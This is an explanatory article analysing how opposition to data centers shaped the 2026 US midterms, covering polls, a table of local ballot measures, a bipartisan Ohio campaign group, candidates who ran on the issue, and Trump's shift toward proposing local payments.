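Voters increasingly connect data centers with Republicans. In Politico's October poll, nearly half named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January, and 44 percent named Democrats as the party that would stop local development. Candidates' ads probably strengthened both impressions. In closely contested races for Congress and governor, 579 ads mentioned data centers, nearly always negatively, and Democrats ran almost 80 percent of them.

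Democrats also gain more than Republicans from opposing a project. Forty-seven percent of respondents said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, while 36 percent said so about a Republican. Voters may find opposition more believable from a Democrat because Trump supports the industry.

Conservative critics of data centers may have trouble changing this impression. In a survey of 1,705 adults from November 6 to 9 (Ipsos, 2026), 79 percent of Republicans had a favorable opinion of Trump, compared with 31 percent for Tucker Carlson and 6 percent for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the House version of the federal moratorium bill. A Republican who agrees with much of the bill may still not want to support it because she introduced it.

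### The ballot measures of November 3

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data center opponents won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article on the election reference site Ballotpedia.

| Measure | Number | States | Result |
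|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban with exceptions, or only on large data centers | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Other limits or statements of opposition | 7 | Ohio (4), Illinois (2), Wisconsin | Approved |
| Nonbinding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
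| Approval of a particular site or set of terms | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Data center opponents won whether their side was "yes" or "no" on the ballot, so the results don't just reflect a habit of approving or rejecting whatever is proposed. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centers and other developments. Bloomberg's headline slightly overstated this result as a vote in favor of data centers, since people can reject an extra review without wanting a data center.

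Politico counted only about 20 because it covered measures to ban or pause construction. Bonatesta's list gives the same total, with 17 full or partial bans and three moratoriums. CNBC's count also includes nonbinding statements and measures on zoning, tax guarantees and individual sites.

#### Republican and Democratic places

*Trump's AI push collides with data center backlash* (Long, 2026) reports that 13 of Politico's 20 measures were in Republican-led districts. Data center opponents won all 20. If Republicans had voted with Trump on the issue, opponents would probably have lost at least some of the 13.

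The comparison is rough because Long does not define a Republican-led district, and a small city can vote very differently from the district around it. Opponents could also have won by much smaller margins in Republican places. A proper comparison would set each measure's result beside the Republican vote in the same precincts.

Ottawa, Kansas, is one of the clearer examples of the coalition surviving party politics. Its county, Franklin, voted heavily for Trump in 2024. Michael Lewis, the spokesman for the campaign to restrict data centers there, was running for the state legislature as a Democrat, which gave local Republicans an easy reason to treat the measure as a Democratic one. Voters still approved the measure, which bans data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

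The industry put little pressure on opponents in Ottawa. A Virginia group called Defend US PAC spent $3,743 on advertising against the measures there and in Emporia, Kansas, between July 23 and October 20. Opponents of fracking faced a long lobbying campaign, and so little advertising can't show how these voters would respond to one. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, has started a national advertising campaign about the economic benefits of data centers. It warned that the measures would signal to businesses that a town was "closed for business."

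Ballot measures also tend to come from places where people have already organized. The 40 victories show that opponents can win in Republican towns where they collect signatures and campaign, but not what would happen in a Republican town chosen at random. Polls are better evidence of that, and they find Republicans much more divided than the ballot results suggest.

#### Conserve Ohio

Ohio had 21 of the 41 data center measures, more than any other state (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). One reason was Conserve Ohio, a political action committee that Nick Owens and Austin Baurichter founded. Owens is a lifelong Republican who voted for Trump, and Baurichter calls himself a "left-leaning independent."

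They first sought a statewide ballot measure to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, but it failed to qualify. They then helped 10 communities get measures of their own. Trapnell reported that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury approved bans with the same limit.

Conserve Ohio is a left-right coalition in the strict sense because people from both sides founded it and run it together. Owens and Baurichter only had to agree on one sentence of law and collect signatures for it. Humans First also needed a shared position on Trump, and it soon split. Conserve Ohio may find it harder to stay united if it endorses candidates.

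### Candidates who ran on the issue

Democrats who wanted to restrict data centers won some of the largest races in the country. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot*, lists several of them:

- In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which could cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who had demanded a moratorium until the legislature could meet, defeated Governor Greg Abbott.
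- In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after calling for a statewide pause. Democrats also took a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission, which gave them control of it for the first time since 1996.
- In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat. He had campaigned in Ypsilanti Township shortly before the election and supported a local moratorium there.
- In Maine, Hannah Pingree won the governorship after supporting a pause.

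In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Republican Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers." Both men had previously been friendlier to the industry. In August the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned technology companies that Husted could lose his seat over data centers. Husted backed a bill that would have asked states to consider ways to keep data centers from raising power bills, but it failed in the Senate.

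Several Republicans had turned against data centers too. Vivek Ramaswamy, the party's nominee for governor of Ohio, called in August for a moratorium on construction until the state passed new rules, and wanted companies to pay the power bills of people who live nearby. His Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, had already proposed a conditional moratorium (Keith, 2026, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*), so both parties' candidates had campaigned for a pause.

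Other Republicans changed position and lost. Mike Rogers, who ran against El-Sayed in Michigan, said in August that he supported a pause. Abbott issued only recommendations in June, but Texas later joined New York in pausing permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

#### Why the wins don't show that data centers decided them

If data centers had decided these races, Rogers and Abbott should have gained votes by moving toward their opponents' positions on the issue. Perhaps they did, and would otherwise have lost by more. Or voters may not have believed the shift, or most may have been voting about something else.

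Voters had many other issues to consider in 2026, and a Democrat with no opinion on data centers would have done well that year. Ipsos found just after the election that 65 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's performance and 73 percent disapproved of his handling of rising prices. Even Republicans were divided on prices, with 46 percent approving and 48 percent disapproving. By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and taken chambers from Republicans in states as different as Texas and New Hampshire.

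Data centers may still have mattered in close races, especially where candidates connected them with electricity bills. El-Sayed, for example, treated them as part of the rising cost of living, so even with good data it would be hard to separate the effect of data centers on his vote from the effect of living costs. In Politico's October poll, 46 percent of Americans could not say where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

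Claims about the issue's effect on elections often come with weak evidence. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23, says opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the midterms. But people can oppose a nearby data center and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

Candidates who opposed data centers had mixed results in the 2026 primaries. In August, DiFelice (2026) argued in *How the Data Center Resistance Is Shaping the Midterms*, an article for Food & Water Watch's political affiliate, that such candidates were winning. William Lawrence won a Democratic House primary in Michigan against two better-funded candidates who had rejected a national moratorium. He hadn't planned to run on data centers, but developers proposed four in the district after he entered the race, according to Cama (2026) in *Sunrise co-founder bets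 on data centers in House bid*. Francesca Hong made a moratorium central to her campaign for governor of Wisconsin, but she lost her primary even though recent polls had favored her.

### Trump's change of tone

Trump defended data centers for most of the year. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big one because of the jobs and taxes. He conceded that the industry needed "a little public relations help," according to ABC News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026). He was harsher on social media, where he accused communities that blocked data centers of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar. His post about a conspiracy followed on September 14.

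By late October, Trump was responding to opponents of data centers by proposing local payments. On October 20 he told reporters that residents or local teachers could receive a payout, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). The next day he urged developers to "MAKE DEALS" with host towns and to pay a "dividend" to the community, to individuals, or to both. He said he had seen unpopular data centers become "extremely popular" once a town had a financial deal.

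In the same post, Trump said that large new data centers were "mandated by me" to generate their own electricity (Quasim, 2026, *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers*). But the agreements that companies reached with the White House in March were voluntary, and the dividend would be too.

Trump's tone had changed more than his position. He still wanted the data centers built, but he had stopped treating all opponents as fools or traitors and had begun to treat some as people who wanted a better deal. Many opponents fit that description. Brenna Williams in Box Elder County, Utah, first objected to the tax terms, and a new board in King George County, Virginia, demanded better terms from Amazon instead of rejecting its project.

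Payments would not win over every opponent. Officials in Ypsilanti Township rejected the University of Michigan's offer of community benefits, and money would not satisfy someone who objects to nuclear weapons research or fears for a spring that waters cattle. Payments from companies might divide opponents by their objections rather than by party. They would also give neighbors the kind of financial stake that gas royalties gave rural landowners.

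McKenzie Wilson, a strategist at the progressive firm Blue Rose Research, warned Democrats before the election that Trump might switch sides completely. If he did, many Republicans who had stayed loyal to him would be free to join the opposition, and Democrats would lose some of their advantage on the issue. Trump had not switched sides completely by Election Day.

### After the vote

Neither party has settled on a single position since the midterms. On December 2, Republican commissioners in Box Elder County banned large data centers, seven months after approving one. The same day, a Democratic state senator in New York urged the Democratic governor to sign a stricter moratorium than the one the governor had ordered.

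The new officials can act on their promises, though some will need Republican votes. This will be easiest for Democrats in Maine, where the legislature passed a moratorium in 2026 and only Governor Janet Mills's veto stopped it. Pingree could sign a similar bill. In Georgia, the new Democratic majority on the Public Service Commission can influence how much households pay toward the cost of serving data centers, whatever the legislature does.

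Texas will be a better test of whether left and right can still work together. When its legislature meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold the governorship and the House, but Republicans will still control the Senate, so any new law on data centers will need support from both parties. Republican senators will have to choose between voting with rural constituents who don't want a data center nearby and denying a new Democratic governor a victory.
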